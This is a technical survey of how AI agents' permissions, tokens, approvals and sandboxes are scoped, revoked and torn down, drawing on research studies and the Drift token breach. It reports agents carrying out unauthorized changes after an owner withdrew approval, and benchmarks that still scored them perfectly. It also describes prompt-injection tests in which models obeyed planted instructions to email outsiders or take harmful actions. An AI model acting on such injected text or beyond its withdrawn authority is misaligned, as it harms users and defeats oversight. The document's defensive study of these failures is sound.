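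The comparison somewhat overstates the limit's advantage. At 100 operations per step, an agent uses up its 50 operations in half a step, so a token that lasted half a step would have worked equally well. The limit's real advantage is that it still holds if a thief works ten times faster than the agent did. However, a limit of 50 is far too high if one of those operations is deleting a database. Parakhin estimates the overhead of renewing at between 2 and 10 percent. The figures come from a simulation whose assumptions largely determine the outcome, so they illustrate the formula and do not test how often real agents misuse tokens.

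A common compromise is to issue short-lived, self-contained tokens and refuse a revoked agent a new one when it asks. Services do not have to contact the issuer on each request, but a revoked agent can keep its access until its current token expires. For faster revocation, South points to the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation protocol that lets an issuer notify services of a revocation almost immediately.

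Revoking a token may also leave the agent's registration in place. South warns that a compromised agent can remain a dormant threat after its credentials are revoked, because its identity and the trust relationships attached to it still exist. When an agent is retired or seriously compromised, the organization should delete its identity and tell every connected service to remove it.

### Refresh tokens and the Drift breach

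A refresh token is a longer-lived credential that a program uses to get new access tokens without asking the user to approve the connection again. This is convenient, but it can undo most of the benefit of short-lived access tokens. If the shop's access tokens last five minutes and the refresh token lasts 90 days, anyone with the refresh token can keep renewing access for 90 days. In the earlier renewal formula, r is almost 1. An administrator who checks only the access token's setting will see the five-minute limit and miss the 90-day one.

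An agent can end up with standing access without anyone deciding to grant it. For example, a developer connects an agent to a mailbox for one afternoon's work and clicks "allow", and the harness stores the refresh token. The token still works months after the task is finished.

A breach in August 2025 showed how much data stored tokens can expose if they are stolen. Many companies had connected Drift, an AI chat tool for websites from the sales-software company Salesloft, to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that, from August 8 until at least August 18, an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. Google's analysts told reporters that more than 700 organizations might be affected. The intruder also used stolen tokens to get into a small number of Google Workspace email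 accounts.

On August 20 Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. They needed to revoke both, because anyone holding a working refresh token could have used it to replace an expired access token. Shorter-lived access tokens alone would therefore have done little to protect a customer whose refresh token had leaked.

Google found that the intruder also searched the exported data for other credentials, such as passwords and cloud keys. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data, left in support records over time by customers and staff. It replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Expiry can prevent usable tokens from accumulating this way, since a token in an old support record is harmless if it expired the same day.

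Okta said the intruder had also tried one of its Drift tokens. The attempt failed because Okta had restricted the token to approved network addresses. This kind of restriction is cruder than proof of possession but has a similar effect, since the token does not work from the thief's own computer.

The Drift case is a fair warning about agents, although no AI model misbehaved and a similar theft could have happened with any connected software. Salesloft held tokens for hundreds of customers, as an agent provider or a broker might. A website's chat tool also has no final task to mark when its access should end, because visitors can arrive at any hour. For such a service, the provider can bind the refresh token to one machine, give it a final end date, or replace it at every use so that a second use of the old one raises an alarm. The service will still have standing access, so the scope of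 that access matters more than how often the access token changes.

### Passing authority to another agent

Larger jobs often involve several agents. The coding agent might hand the traffic test to a testing agent, which asks a third agent to start the servers. If each one passes along the same token, the last agent can do everything the first could.

Attenuation is the rule that an agent may pass on less authority than it has but never more. In Tallam's notation, Kᵢ is the set of permissions at step i of the chain and τᵢ is their lifetime, and every delegation must satisfy

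Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ and τᵢ₊₁ ≤ τᵢ

The last agent has only the permissions that appear in every set in the chain and have not expired. Suppose the developer can edit code, start servers and send mail. The coding agent receives the first two permissions and passes only the right to start servers to the testing agent. Someone who takes over the testing agent can start servers but cannot edit code or send mail.

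If lifetimes are durations, the lifetime rule can let a delegated permission outlast the one it came from. For example, the coding agent might get a 60-minute permission at noon and pass it on to the testing agent at 12:50, also for 60 minutes. The second lifetime is no longer than the first, so it meets the rule, but the testing agent's permission would run until 1:50, 50 minutes after the coding agent's ends. Tallam's design avoids this by checking every link in the chain when the agent acts, so the testing agent also loses its permission at 1:00. A service that checks only the last token needs a stricter rule that no token can expire later than its parent. Tallam tested the core of the policy engine without live agents, and attenuation worked correctly in every trial.

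OAuth token exchange can produce narrower tokens for a delegation chain, but each agent has to contact the issuer before it can delegate. Tallam adds that the protocol does not enforce this narrowing, so an agent could receive broader permissions than an earlier agent in the chain had, if the issuer allowed it. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that OAuth handled one step of delegation well but that no deployed standard covered verifying longer chains.

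Macaroons, a type of token that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let an agent narrow its own token without contacting the issuer. They use HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose that the issuer has a secret and creates the first code. The coding agent then adds two restrictions:

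s₀ = HMAC(secret, "request 123")

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "test servers only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "ends 12:05")

The coding agent passes on the three pieces of text and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. The testing agent can add another restriction by using s₂ as the next key. It cannot remove "ends 12:05", because it would need s₁ to make a valid token without that text. If it adds "ends 2:00", the token contains both limits and the earlier one still applies. The token's design therefore enforces the lifetime rule, so nobody has to trust the testing agent to obey it. To check the token, the issuer starts with its secret and repeats the calculation.

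Veski and colleagues use macaroons in their prototype. Delegation operations were 30 times faster than with OAuth token exchange, and delegation added about half as much delay. This is useful when agents delegate constantly, but the prototype assumes that the code around the model handles tokens correctly, even though the model's reasoning may go wrong. A badly written harness could still pass on its original broad token instead of the narrowed one, and the cryptography would not prevent it.

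Biscuits are similar tokens that use public-key signatures, so a service can check them without the issuer's secret. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) builds on them in a protocol for identifying agents and their delegations across common agent standards. An agent's published identity can include a maximum delegation depth, which is three in the paper's example. A depth limit keeps the chain of delegations short enough for someone to follow, though it does not narrow any single permission.

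Attenuation also fails to enforce a shared total. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorizes the purchase of one item, and the agent delegates to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one. Together they can buy two without either exceeding its own limit. Similarly, ten agents limited to 50 operations each can perform 500. The agents need a shared record where each purchase is reserved before it is made. Checking the record and making the reservation must happen in a single step so that two agents cannot both claim the last item.

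*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, combines many of these ideas in a wider framework. For high-stakes work, agents would get permissions only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate. An agent that delegates part of its task would pass on only the permissions that part requires. Separate rules would govern which permissions it may give to others, since an agent can be competent at a job without being a good judge of other agents. At certain points in a long chain of delegation, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask a person for renewed authority.

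For routine work that is easy to reverse, the framework would let trusted agents keep standing permissions. This would save time, but permissions could then accumulate, which expiry is meant to prevent. Another proposal would cancel all the active tokens in a chain if an agent's reputation suddenly fell or a monitor detected suspicious behaviour. Tomašev and colleagues suggest macaroon or Biscuit tokens for carrying the permissions, but only as examples for developers to explore. They did not build or test the framework.

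### Ending a chain or renewing it

Cancelling every token in a chain is hard. South calls revocation a "largely unsolved" problem in systems where agents narrow tokens without contacting the issuer, because the user can revoke the first agent's access while later agents still hold working tokens. Much depends on how services check tokens. In Veski and colleagues' design, services ask the issuer to verify each macaroon, so the issuer could in principle refuse everything that descends from request 123. A service that checks Biscuits on its own doesn't learn of a revocation unless someone notifies it.

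Revoking everything below the first agent can also remove too much. Suppose two developers' coding agents use the same testing agent, and one developer withdraws permission. The testing agent should stop that developer's work but continue the other's. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) treats delegations as links in a graph. When someone removes a link, an agent loses its authority if no authorized user can reach it any longer. The second developer can still reach the testing agent, so it keeps working.

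*VERA* defines the correct result of a revocation and leaves other software to deliver the message. It calculates the remaining exposure as v × (TTL + δ), where v is the request rate, TTL is the token's lifetime and δ is the time the revocation takes to spread. With ten requests a second, a five-minute token and a two-second delay, the revoked agent could make about 3,020 more requests. Almost all of them come from the token's lifetime, so faster messages would hardly help unless services acted on them before the token expired.

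Even a perfect map of the delegations may not be enough. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that cutting off all the later agents can still miss something that one of them has already passed to a system outside the chain, such as a message, a prepared change or a booking for a server to start at midnight.

Some tasks last much longer than a token sensibly should. South gives the example of an agent that sets up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits over several weeks. A token tied to somebody's login session would expire long before the agent finished. South concludes that such an agent needs a durable identity of its own, and warns that this identity would be a valuable target. The agent's permissions can still be temporary, because Tallam's architecture can grant them for short periods through recorded renewals.

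With one-day permissions, a two-week job needs 14 grants. A manager who checks the record on day nine can see that the agent still has access to the payroll system, ask why, and let that permission lapse while renewing the others. A permission that one agent delegates to another cannot outlast the delegating agent's own, so if the manager stops renewing the first permission, every permission derived from it eventually expires, even if a revocation message never arrives.

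A refresh token also turns long access into a series of short grants, but it normally works as long as it is valid, even if no one needs the work anymore. The controller's renewals improve on this only if each one depends on whether the new employee's setup is still unfinished and which systems the agent has yet to use.

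## Withdrawing permissions when the step that needed them ends

A token that expires with its task can still last longer than the agent needs it. Suppose the coding agent rents its test server in the fifth minute of the twenty-minute job, shuts it down in the tenth, and spends the rest tidying the code and writing to the colleague who looks after payments. If its cloud token lasts until the job ends, the agent can still start servers in the last ten minutes, when it no longer needs any. During those minutes it may read test logs and other people's comments, and somebody could have planted an instruction in either. The gap hardly matters in a two-minute refund investigation, but it could last for days in a new employee's two-week setup.

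A cap on the number of operations does not prevent misuse either. In one scenario in *AGENTCAP* (2026), credentials limited only by lifetime and number of operations allowed eight calls before reaching the cap. The paper's permission system for agents, which also restricts what each request may do, completed the job and blocked all three malicious calls.

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term privilege creep for leftover authority that builds up during a task. Checking each action as it happens does not reveal this buildup, because every action may be allowed while unused permissions accumulate. Yu and colleagues therefore record what the agent could do at every step as well as what it did.

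Researchers have paid little attention to withdrawing permissions. Only 72 of the 435 works covered by *Always-On Agents* deal with authority. Those 72 offer ways to grant and check permissions, but almost none to revoke them while work continues or let them expire.

### Four regimes and two measures

Yu and colleagues compare four ways of managing an agent's permissions during a task:

- **Full access** gives the agent every permission in its area of work until the task ends.
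- **Task scope** gives it everything the task will need, and nothing else, from the start.
- **On demand** starts with nothing and adds each permission when a step first needs it, but never takes one back.
- **Step lease** grants only what the current step needs and withdraws it when the step ends.

Let Aₜ be the set of permissions that the agent could use at step t, and Pₜ the set that the step needs. Capability-step exposure (CSE) counts the permissions that are in Aₜ but not in Pₜ, and adds up the counts over the whole task:

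CSE = Σ |Aₜ \ Pₜ|

Each spare permission is counted once for every step it is held, so two held for three steps count as six. Residual privilege debt is the number of permissions that still work after the last step.

An agent that reads a file, changes a configuration setting and sends a status message needs a different permission for each step.

| Regime | Spare while reading | Spare while configuring | Spare while messaging | Exposure | Debt at the end |
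|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task scope | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| On demand | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Step lease | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table omits full access because its score depends on how many other permissions exist. If there were ten permissions in all, nine would be spare at each step and the exposure would be 27.

Half of the task-scope exposure comes from permissions that the agent received too early, such as the right to send messages while it was still reading, and half from permissions that it kept too long. Granting permissions on demand removes only the first half, so under both regimes the agent ends the task holding the same permissions it no longer needs.

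Total exposure grows quickly with the length of the task. If a task has n steps and each needs a different permission, the exposure is n(n − 1) under task scope and half that on demand. For 20 steps, that is 380 and 190. Real tasks reuse permissions, which slows this growth, but an early permission can still sit unused for longer in a long task.

Yu and colleagues replayed 12 invented workflows, each with four to seven steps, in file storage, communication and cloud operations. The averages were:

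| Regime | Exposure | Part of it after last use | Debt at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| Task scope | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
| On demand | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Step lease | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The replay's design largely determined the results in the last three rows. The formula above gives averages of exactly 26 and 13 for an even mix of workflows with four, five, six and seven steps. The 117.33 depends on how many unneeded permissions the researchers put in each area. The replay therefore confirms that the measures behave as defined, but it is not evidence of how much creep occurs in real deployments.

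The middle column is still useful because it shows that a team moving from full access to granting on demand could report an 89 percent fall in exposure without withdrawing a single permission after use. Anyone who measures exposure should separate permissions the agent never needed from those it received early and those it kept too long, because each problem has a different remedy.

A small live test checked whether the leftover permissions could do harm. Qwen2 7B, a small language model, worked in a simulated mail system where it had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In 12 of the 24 runs, a delivery receipt that arrived after the reply contained an instruction to send another email to an outsider. The model tried to send it all 12 times. The email went out in all nine of these runs under the first three regimes, but in none of the three under the step lease,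 because the right to send had ended with the first email. The agent finished its required work in all 24 runs. The test covered one workflow with one weak model, and the three repetitions under each regime produced identical choices, so the result illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate a success rate.

### Working out what a step needs

The step lease scores zero because Yu and colleagues specified in advance what every step required. They describe this as an oracle and treat the result as an upper bound. In practice, a person or program has to decide what each step requires, and will sometimes get it wrong.

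Even deciding which permissions a whole task needs is hard. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested three classifiers that read a task's description and predict which of 15 permissions it needs. On 100 office tasks, the classifiers granted an unnecessary permission in 23 to 42 percent of cases and withheld a necessary one in 11 to 43 percent. The classifier that granted unnecessary permissions most often withheld necessary ones least often.

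Prediction still has some value despite these errors. Noyan compared each arrangement with an agent that holds all 15 permissions, weighting the permissions by risk. Limits set by department removed 27.9 percent of the weighted total, and adding a prediction for each task raised this to 84.4 percent. The higher figure slightly overstates the benefit because it includes permissions that the classifier was wrong to remove.

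Sometimes there is no single smallest permission for a classifier to find. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of reading information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Either of two permissions is sufficient. One covers 286 operations across 10 services and allows changes to BigQuery data, while the other covers 565 operations across 27 services but is read-only. Neither contains the other, so which is smaller depends on whether the team worries more about changes or about disclosure.

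Xu generated tasks from the vendors' published permission tables and found such ties in 3.2 percent of tasks on Google's services and in about 30 to 33 percent on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace services. Real workloads may differ. On Google's services, choosing the smallest permission at each step gave the smallest set for the whole workflow at least 98.8 percent of the time, so a system using step leases would rarely lose anything by deciding one step at a time.

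Another option is to have a second language model judge each action the agent proposes. Several coding agents already have a mode in which such a checker approves actions in place of the user. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker approved 54 percent of the actions labeled in the benchmark as exceeding what the user was entitled to authorize or meant to allow. Codex's approved 93 percent and Qwen Code's 80 percent.

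Most of the problems came from incomplete requests. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules, the checkers' approval rate for those 132 actions fell from 67–92 percent to 8–26 percent. Using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably help. Agents that knew the rules proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 repeated tasks.

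For a step lease, someone has to describe the task's boundaries before the agent starts, because a checker cannot enforce a limit that nobody has stated. This is true even if software then sets when each permission begins and ends.

### Closing a grant when the tests pass

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system for coding agents. For each task, someone writes a contract that lists what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later, which events end each extra permission, and what it may never do. PORTICO enforces the contract by controlling the model's access to its tools.

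Suppose an agent has to add a timeout setting in one file and pass it on to a second file. It starts with access to only the first file and its tests. When it needs the second file, it requests access. PORTICO finds a matching rule in the contract and issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file and only while the grant is open. The agent reads and edits the file through the handle. Once the tests pass, PORTICO closes the grant, removes the handle from the options shown to the model, and rejects any later attempt to use it, so the agent can no longer open the file even if it remembers the file's name.

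An agent that could decide when its own step ended could keep its access indefinitely. PORTICO accepts signals from the workflow software, decisions by an authenticated person, and test results, but only from tests that it launched itself. The model cannot close or extend a grant by stating that it has finished or needs more time. Reopening a closed grant requires a new event from one of these sources, such as the start of another subtask. Renewal therefore depends on a check that the agent can fail, which is necessary for short lifetimes to help.

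To isolate the effect of closure, Santos-Grueiro built a second version that made the same grants at the same moments but never closed them. In ten runs, the agent tried to reread a file after the work that required it had ended. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts, and the second version permitted them all. Both versions completed the task every time. In six scripted cases where the agent tried to write to a file after closure, the second version carried out all six writes and PORTICO carried out none. As with the step lease, these outcomes follow from the design, but they show that closing a grant need not disturb the work that came before it.

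Withdrawing permissions when a step ends can disrupt later work. On a set of 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents under PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permitted tools. Most of PORTICO's successes depended on the ability to request more access, since agents held to their initial permissions completed only 21 percent. In further trials on real software projects, agents under PORTICO completed 31 of 42 tasks, while agents whose grants never closed completed all 42. Some contracts had ended a grant too early or provided no way to reopen it, and some models did not request access again.

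*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that studies almost always omit the rate of wrongful refusals, although a system that refused everything would block every attack. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts take to write. The effort is probably worthwhile for a task that agents repeat every day, but few developers would write a contract for a single twenty-minute fix.

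Withdrawing a permission does not remove what the model has already read from its context. An agent that has read customer records and later gains permission to send email could send those records out, even though it can no longer open the database. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose treating a session that has read private data as still holding it until the context is discarded. They would forbid any session from combining private data, untrusted input and a way to send information out or make changes.

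In a scheme proposed by Parkinson and colleagues, an agent leases extra permissions and pays for them from a limited budget. The price is multiplied by 1.5 once a session has one of the three properties and by 3 once it has two, and the agent cannot buy the third. The agent sees these prices while it plans, so it could choose a cheaper route or give back a permission early. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested the idea, so it is unclear whether agents would do so.

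### Approvals that coding agents keep

Many coding agents already ask the user for permission before a risky action, and some store the answer so that they don't have to ask again. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eight such agents to find out what they store.

Four of the eight coding agents keep approvals that later actions can reuse. The other four are more restrictive. Cline and Continue rely on settings, OpenHands keeps an approval only within one conversation, and Aider stores a rule for refusing an action.

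The four tools with reusable approvals differ mainly in how much of the original action the stored rule retains. When a user approves a command that changes one file's access settings, Gemini CLI stores a rule that allows the same command on any other file.

Zhang and colleagues gave each agent's approval system a history of ordinary programming tasks. They then tested new actions that would have needed the user's approval without that history, and measured the share that the system now allowed without asking.

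| Agent | What a stored approval covers | Share passing silently after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | Any use of the same tool | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI | Any command that runs the same program | 0.84 |
| Codex | Any command that begins in the same way | 0.12 |
| OpenCode | The exact command, within one project | 0.11 |

Goose reached 1.00 after a single task. Gemini CLI went from 0.12 after one task to 0.44 after two, while Codex and OpenCode rose slowly throughout. Each approval was reasonable when the user gave it, but as approvals accumulated, they removed most of the later questions in two of the four agents.

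The researchers then measured how stored approvals affect an attacker's chance of success, using 508 test cases in which material the agent reads contains a harmful request. They ran six models with a simulated approval system in which each approval covered a whole tool, as in Goose. An attack succeeds if the model attempts the harmful action, the system allows it without asking, and the action has the intended effect. The probability of success is the product of those three rates.

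With no history, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted the action in 90 percent of cases, but the approval system stopped every attempt. After 64 earlier tasks, the model attempted it in only 48 percent of cases, but the system let 99.5 percent of those attempts through. Of the attempts let through, 74 percent had the intended effect, so attacks succeeded 35 percent of the time. Attacks succeeded because earlier approvals had removed the approval request that used to stop them, not because the model had become more willing to do harm.

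Narrower approvals helped a great deal. The ranges below are for the four models whose results the stored approvals clearly changed.

| What an old approval covers | Attack success after 64 tasks |
|---|---|
| The whole tool | 11.4–35.1% |
| A wider group, such as one email domain | 1.6–11.6% |
| The exact resource, such as one recipient | 1.2–3.9% |
| Only what the current task justifies | 0% |

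The remaining models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5, seldom attempted the harmful actions, and their results stayed close to zero under every rule. The zero in the bottom row is partly due to the test's design, because every harmful action fell outside the user's current task. An attack might still succeed if it used an action that the task also required.

Exact matching leaves some risk because an approval can match an action but come from a different task. What the action does can also change, since a user who approves a script approves it by name and its contents can change afterwards. In 55 live cases with Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, where the approved action stayed the same but its surroundings changed, stored approvals raised attack success by an average of 24.9 percentage points. Ending approvals with the task would have prevented that reuse, but the user would have been asked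 again in every new task.

### Checking again when an action takes effect

Even a short-lived permission can end after an agent checks it but before the agent acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that reads an approval and prepares a software release. The owner then withdraws the approval. Because the software has not changed, it still passes a check that it is the right version, and the release goes ahead without permission.

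The proposed remedy is commit-time authorization. The service that makes the change lasting, such as the one that publishes the release, checks the permission in the same indivisible operation as the change. If it checked earlier, someone could withdraw the permission between the check and the change.

Seventeen security advisories, all for flaws that vendors have since fixed, show that approvals fail in real products. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, two Cursor and two Claude Code. In 12 of them, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running a command with arguments the user had not seen. In the other five, an approval survived a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script or a tighter policy. Because 13 of the 17 concern one product, the advisories are weak evidence of how common these failures are. They do suggest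 that a service must check both that an approval is still valid and that it covers the exact action.

A service can check every fact correctly and still allow an unauthorized change. Suppose an owner approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. Someone else edits the ticket, creating version 8, and the owner approves a change to that version but then withdraws the approval. The first approval is still valid, and version 8 is current. A service that checked these two facts separately would accept a change to version 8, even though no valid approval covers it. Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, therefore requires all the evidence to belong to the same approval.

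Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice by themselves that an approval has been withdrawn, using five models and 18 tasks. Each model was told that it could make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent finished the task by making an unauthorized change.

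| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused some requests on cybersecurity grounds. The three stronger models almost always obeyed a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly looked for one. It used the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while the others did so in half their runs or fewer. Most of Qwen's failures after a notice happened because it had already sent the change before the notice could arrive. In some of the runs without a signal, nothing the agent could read would have revealed the withdrawal, so even a perfectly careful agent would have gone ahead.

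Ordinary performance tests can miss agents that act after their permission has ended. On three customer-service tasks from an established benchmark, four of the models made the requested change after the customer's permission had ended, but they received full marks every time because scoring was based only on whether the final state of the database was correct.

When the service itself checked permission at the moment of the change, it blocked every unauthorized change, as the design guarantees. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) reports a similar contrast for agents recovering from failed steps. A system that checked permission only once rejected none of 112 scripted operations that relied on permission that was no longer valid, while one that checked before each sensitive operation rejected all 112. Recovery still succeeded in all 16 cases where the permission remained valid.

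An agent can still continue its work after an action is refused. In two programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed a bug and then tried to publish the result after the owner had silently withdrawn approval. All 12 attempts reached the live system when the approval was not checked, and none did when it was. In 11 of the 12 runs with the check, the agent published to a separately approved test system instead, as its instructions allowed. CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

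The method protects only changes that pass through a service that performs the check. It is also harder to apply when one service holds the approvals and another holds the data, because neither can freeze the other's records while it acts. The approval service then issues a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact change. If the owner withdraws approval after the reservation is issued, the change can still go through until the reservation expires. In tests with 16 programs changing different records at once, a reservation lifetime of 300 milliseconds was enough for at least 99.69 percent of the changes to finish. About 4 percent failed when the lifetime was 100 milliseconds. With a lifetime of 10 seconds, a withdrawn approval could have stayed usable for most of the 10 seconds.

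## Destroying sandboxes and expiring cloud resources

When the coding agent's last permission ends, its sandbox still contains a copy of the shop's code, test logs, background programs and perhaps a password that one of those programs holds in memory. A second job in the same sandbox would inherit all of it. Destroying the sandbox prevents that but doesn't affect the test server, which runs on the cloud provider's machines and needs its own end date.

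### The teardown procedure

Teardown has to be planned before the job starts, since a team can safely delete only what it can rebuild or do without. A full cycle has eight steps:

1. Start the sandbox from a known image, which is a stored file system that no earlier agent could alter.
2. Give it only the credentials this job needs.
3. Run the job, with a deadline that the agent cannot move.
4. Copy out the approved results, such as the corrected code and the test report.
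5. End every process, including programs the agent left running in the background.
6. Delete the sandbox with its disks and snapshots.
7. Purge the job's secrets from the harness and revoke them at the issuer.
8. Keep the logs elsewhere, where the agent cannot edit them and teardown does not delete them.

*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes a system that tests websites for security flaws. The system creates a fresh container for each job and gives it only that job's credentials and settings. All the agents on the job share the container, so downloaded tools and login cookies carry over from one step to the next. When the job succeeds or fails, the system stops and removes the container, deletes the job's secrets, and keeps only the evidence and minimal logs. The experiments measured how many flaws the agents found and did not test whether the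 cleanup was complete.

The second and seventh steps are easier if a broker keeps the real secrets outside the sandbox. In *Tracekit Box* (2026), a proxy on the host machine replaces a placeholder with the real value when a request goes to an approved address, and removes that value from any reply. The system also selects, file by file, which of the agent's changes return to the host. This selection matters because only the approved results are meant to survive teardown, and a harmful script among them would survive too.

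If the harness crashes during a job, it cannot destroy the sandbox, so a separate program should destroy any sandbox that passes its deadline. Successful jobs can also leave things behind. *ThunderAgent* (2026) found that disk use on a machine running agents grew in proportion to the number of finished jobs until the disk was full, because the software never removed their container images. An old image mostly wastes space, but a stopped container that is never removed could still hold a customer's data.

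### Containers and virtual machines

Sandboxes differ in how much they share with their host machine. A container has its own view of files, processes and the network, but it uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. *Tracekit Box* notes that a bug in that kernel is a bug in every container on the machine. Some systems reduce the risk by placing a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel.

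A virtual machine has its own kernel. A full virtual machine imitates a complete computer, while a micro-virtual machine, or microVM, keeps the kernel and simulated hardware as small as possible and usually starts faster. *SideKernel* (2026) explains that an agent in a microVM could reach the host only by breaking out of the program that runs the virtual machine. Amazon Web Services runs its customers' code in microVMs, as do several companies that rent out sandboxes for agents. *SideKernel* adds that security also depends on how well the sandbox is built.

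| Type | What it shares with the host | What can outlive it |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel and the hardware | Images, stopped containers and any host folders the agent could write to |
| MicroVM | The hardware, through a small control program | Disk images, snapshots and attached storage |
| Full virtual machine | The hardware, through a larger control program | Disks, snapshots and network addresses, which a cloud provider may keep charging for |

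Stronger isolation protects the host and neighbouring sandboxes, but it does not limit what the agent does through a legitimate connection. An agent with a valid cloud key can rent a server as easily from a microVM as from a container, and the server will keep running after either is destroyed. A shared folder also weakens every type of sandbox equally, because whatever the agent writes there remains when the next sandbox opens it.

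### One sandbox per action, task or project

A team also has to decide how much work to run in each sandbox. If every command runs in a new sandbox, a malicious file from one command cannot affect the next unless the harness copies it across. But *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) notes that managing a container for every command can add considerable overhead. Using a new sandbox each time also breaks work in which one command starts a program and the next one tests it.

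At the other extreme, all the agents on a project can share one long-lived sandbox. AWS introduced such an option in August 2026, according to InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). It lets several agents work in a shared directory on one machine for up to fourteen days. At 40 tasks a day, the online shop would run 560 tasks in that time, and a bad package installed during the first could affect the other 559.

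One sandbox per task is probably the best default. The sandbox then lasts as long as the task's permissions, and the end of the task is an obvious time for the harness to delete everything. A separate sandbox for a single action makes sense when the agent has to open something untrusted, such as an email attachment. A project that takes hours to set up may justify a shared sandbox, but the team should still rebuild it regularly from a clean image.

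### Discarding a sandbox in the middle of a task

Agents spend much of their time waiting for a model to reply, and their sandboxes occupy memory while they wait. Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *TenonAgent*, describe a system that discards a sandbox between two actions and rebuilds it when the agent needs it again. Their aim was to save memory, but first they had to establish when a sandbox contains nothing that the agent still needs. They require four conditions:

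- A controller outside the sandbox holds the conversation and the record of progress.
- Each action runs as a new process, and no later action relies on a background program, an open connection or data in a running program's memory.
- Every file that must last is in a designated directory, and the system can rebuild the rest from a base image.
- The latest action and all the processes it started have ended, and the controller has recorded their results.

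The controller first blocks new actions and checks these conditions using ordinary software rather than a language model. It copies the designated directories to durable storage, then saves a recovery record that identifies the job, the saved files and the base image. It destroys the sandbox only after all these steps succeed. If rebuilding the sandbox later fails, the controller waits and tries again, so the agent never continues with only some of its files.

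Zhang and colleagues ran live agents on two sets of tasks, five times each. These are the averages:

| | Fixing software | Analysing scientific data |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,952.8 | 536.2 |
| Points at which discarding was safe | 93.4% | 100% |
| Sandboxes discarded | 396.8 | 124.4 |
| Time spent discarding and rebuilding | 805 seconds | 530.4 seconds |
| Time per discarded sandbox | About 2 seconds | About 4 seconds |

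The agents solved about as many tasks with the system as without it. Whether discarding sandboxes saves time depends on how many jobs the machine is running. Keeping the sandbox was faster with one job, but with twenty, the idle sandboxes used so much memory that the advantage disappeared. In a separate test on a machine with 8 GB of memory, turning off discarding more than doubled the median time to finish a job.

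The agents almost never needed anything outside the designated directories, so a team can list what carries over and inspect it for anything an intruder may have added.

*TenonAgent* keeps a sandbox whenever it cannot confirm that discarding it is safe. This protects unfinished work, but a background program can be enough to prevent the sandbox from being discarded. Once the task ends or the deadline passes, it is safer to destroy the sandbox anyway and accept that some work may be lost.

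### What a sandbox cannot restore

Suppose an agent corrects records in the shop's customer database and writes a report of its changes in the sandbox. Restoring the sandbox to an earlier state removes the report, but the changes to the database remain. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction between local and remote state. Local state is the files and running programs inside the sandbox, which software can copy and restore. Remote state belongs to an outside service, and the agent can see or change it only through requests the service accepts.

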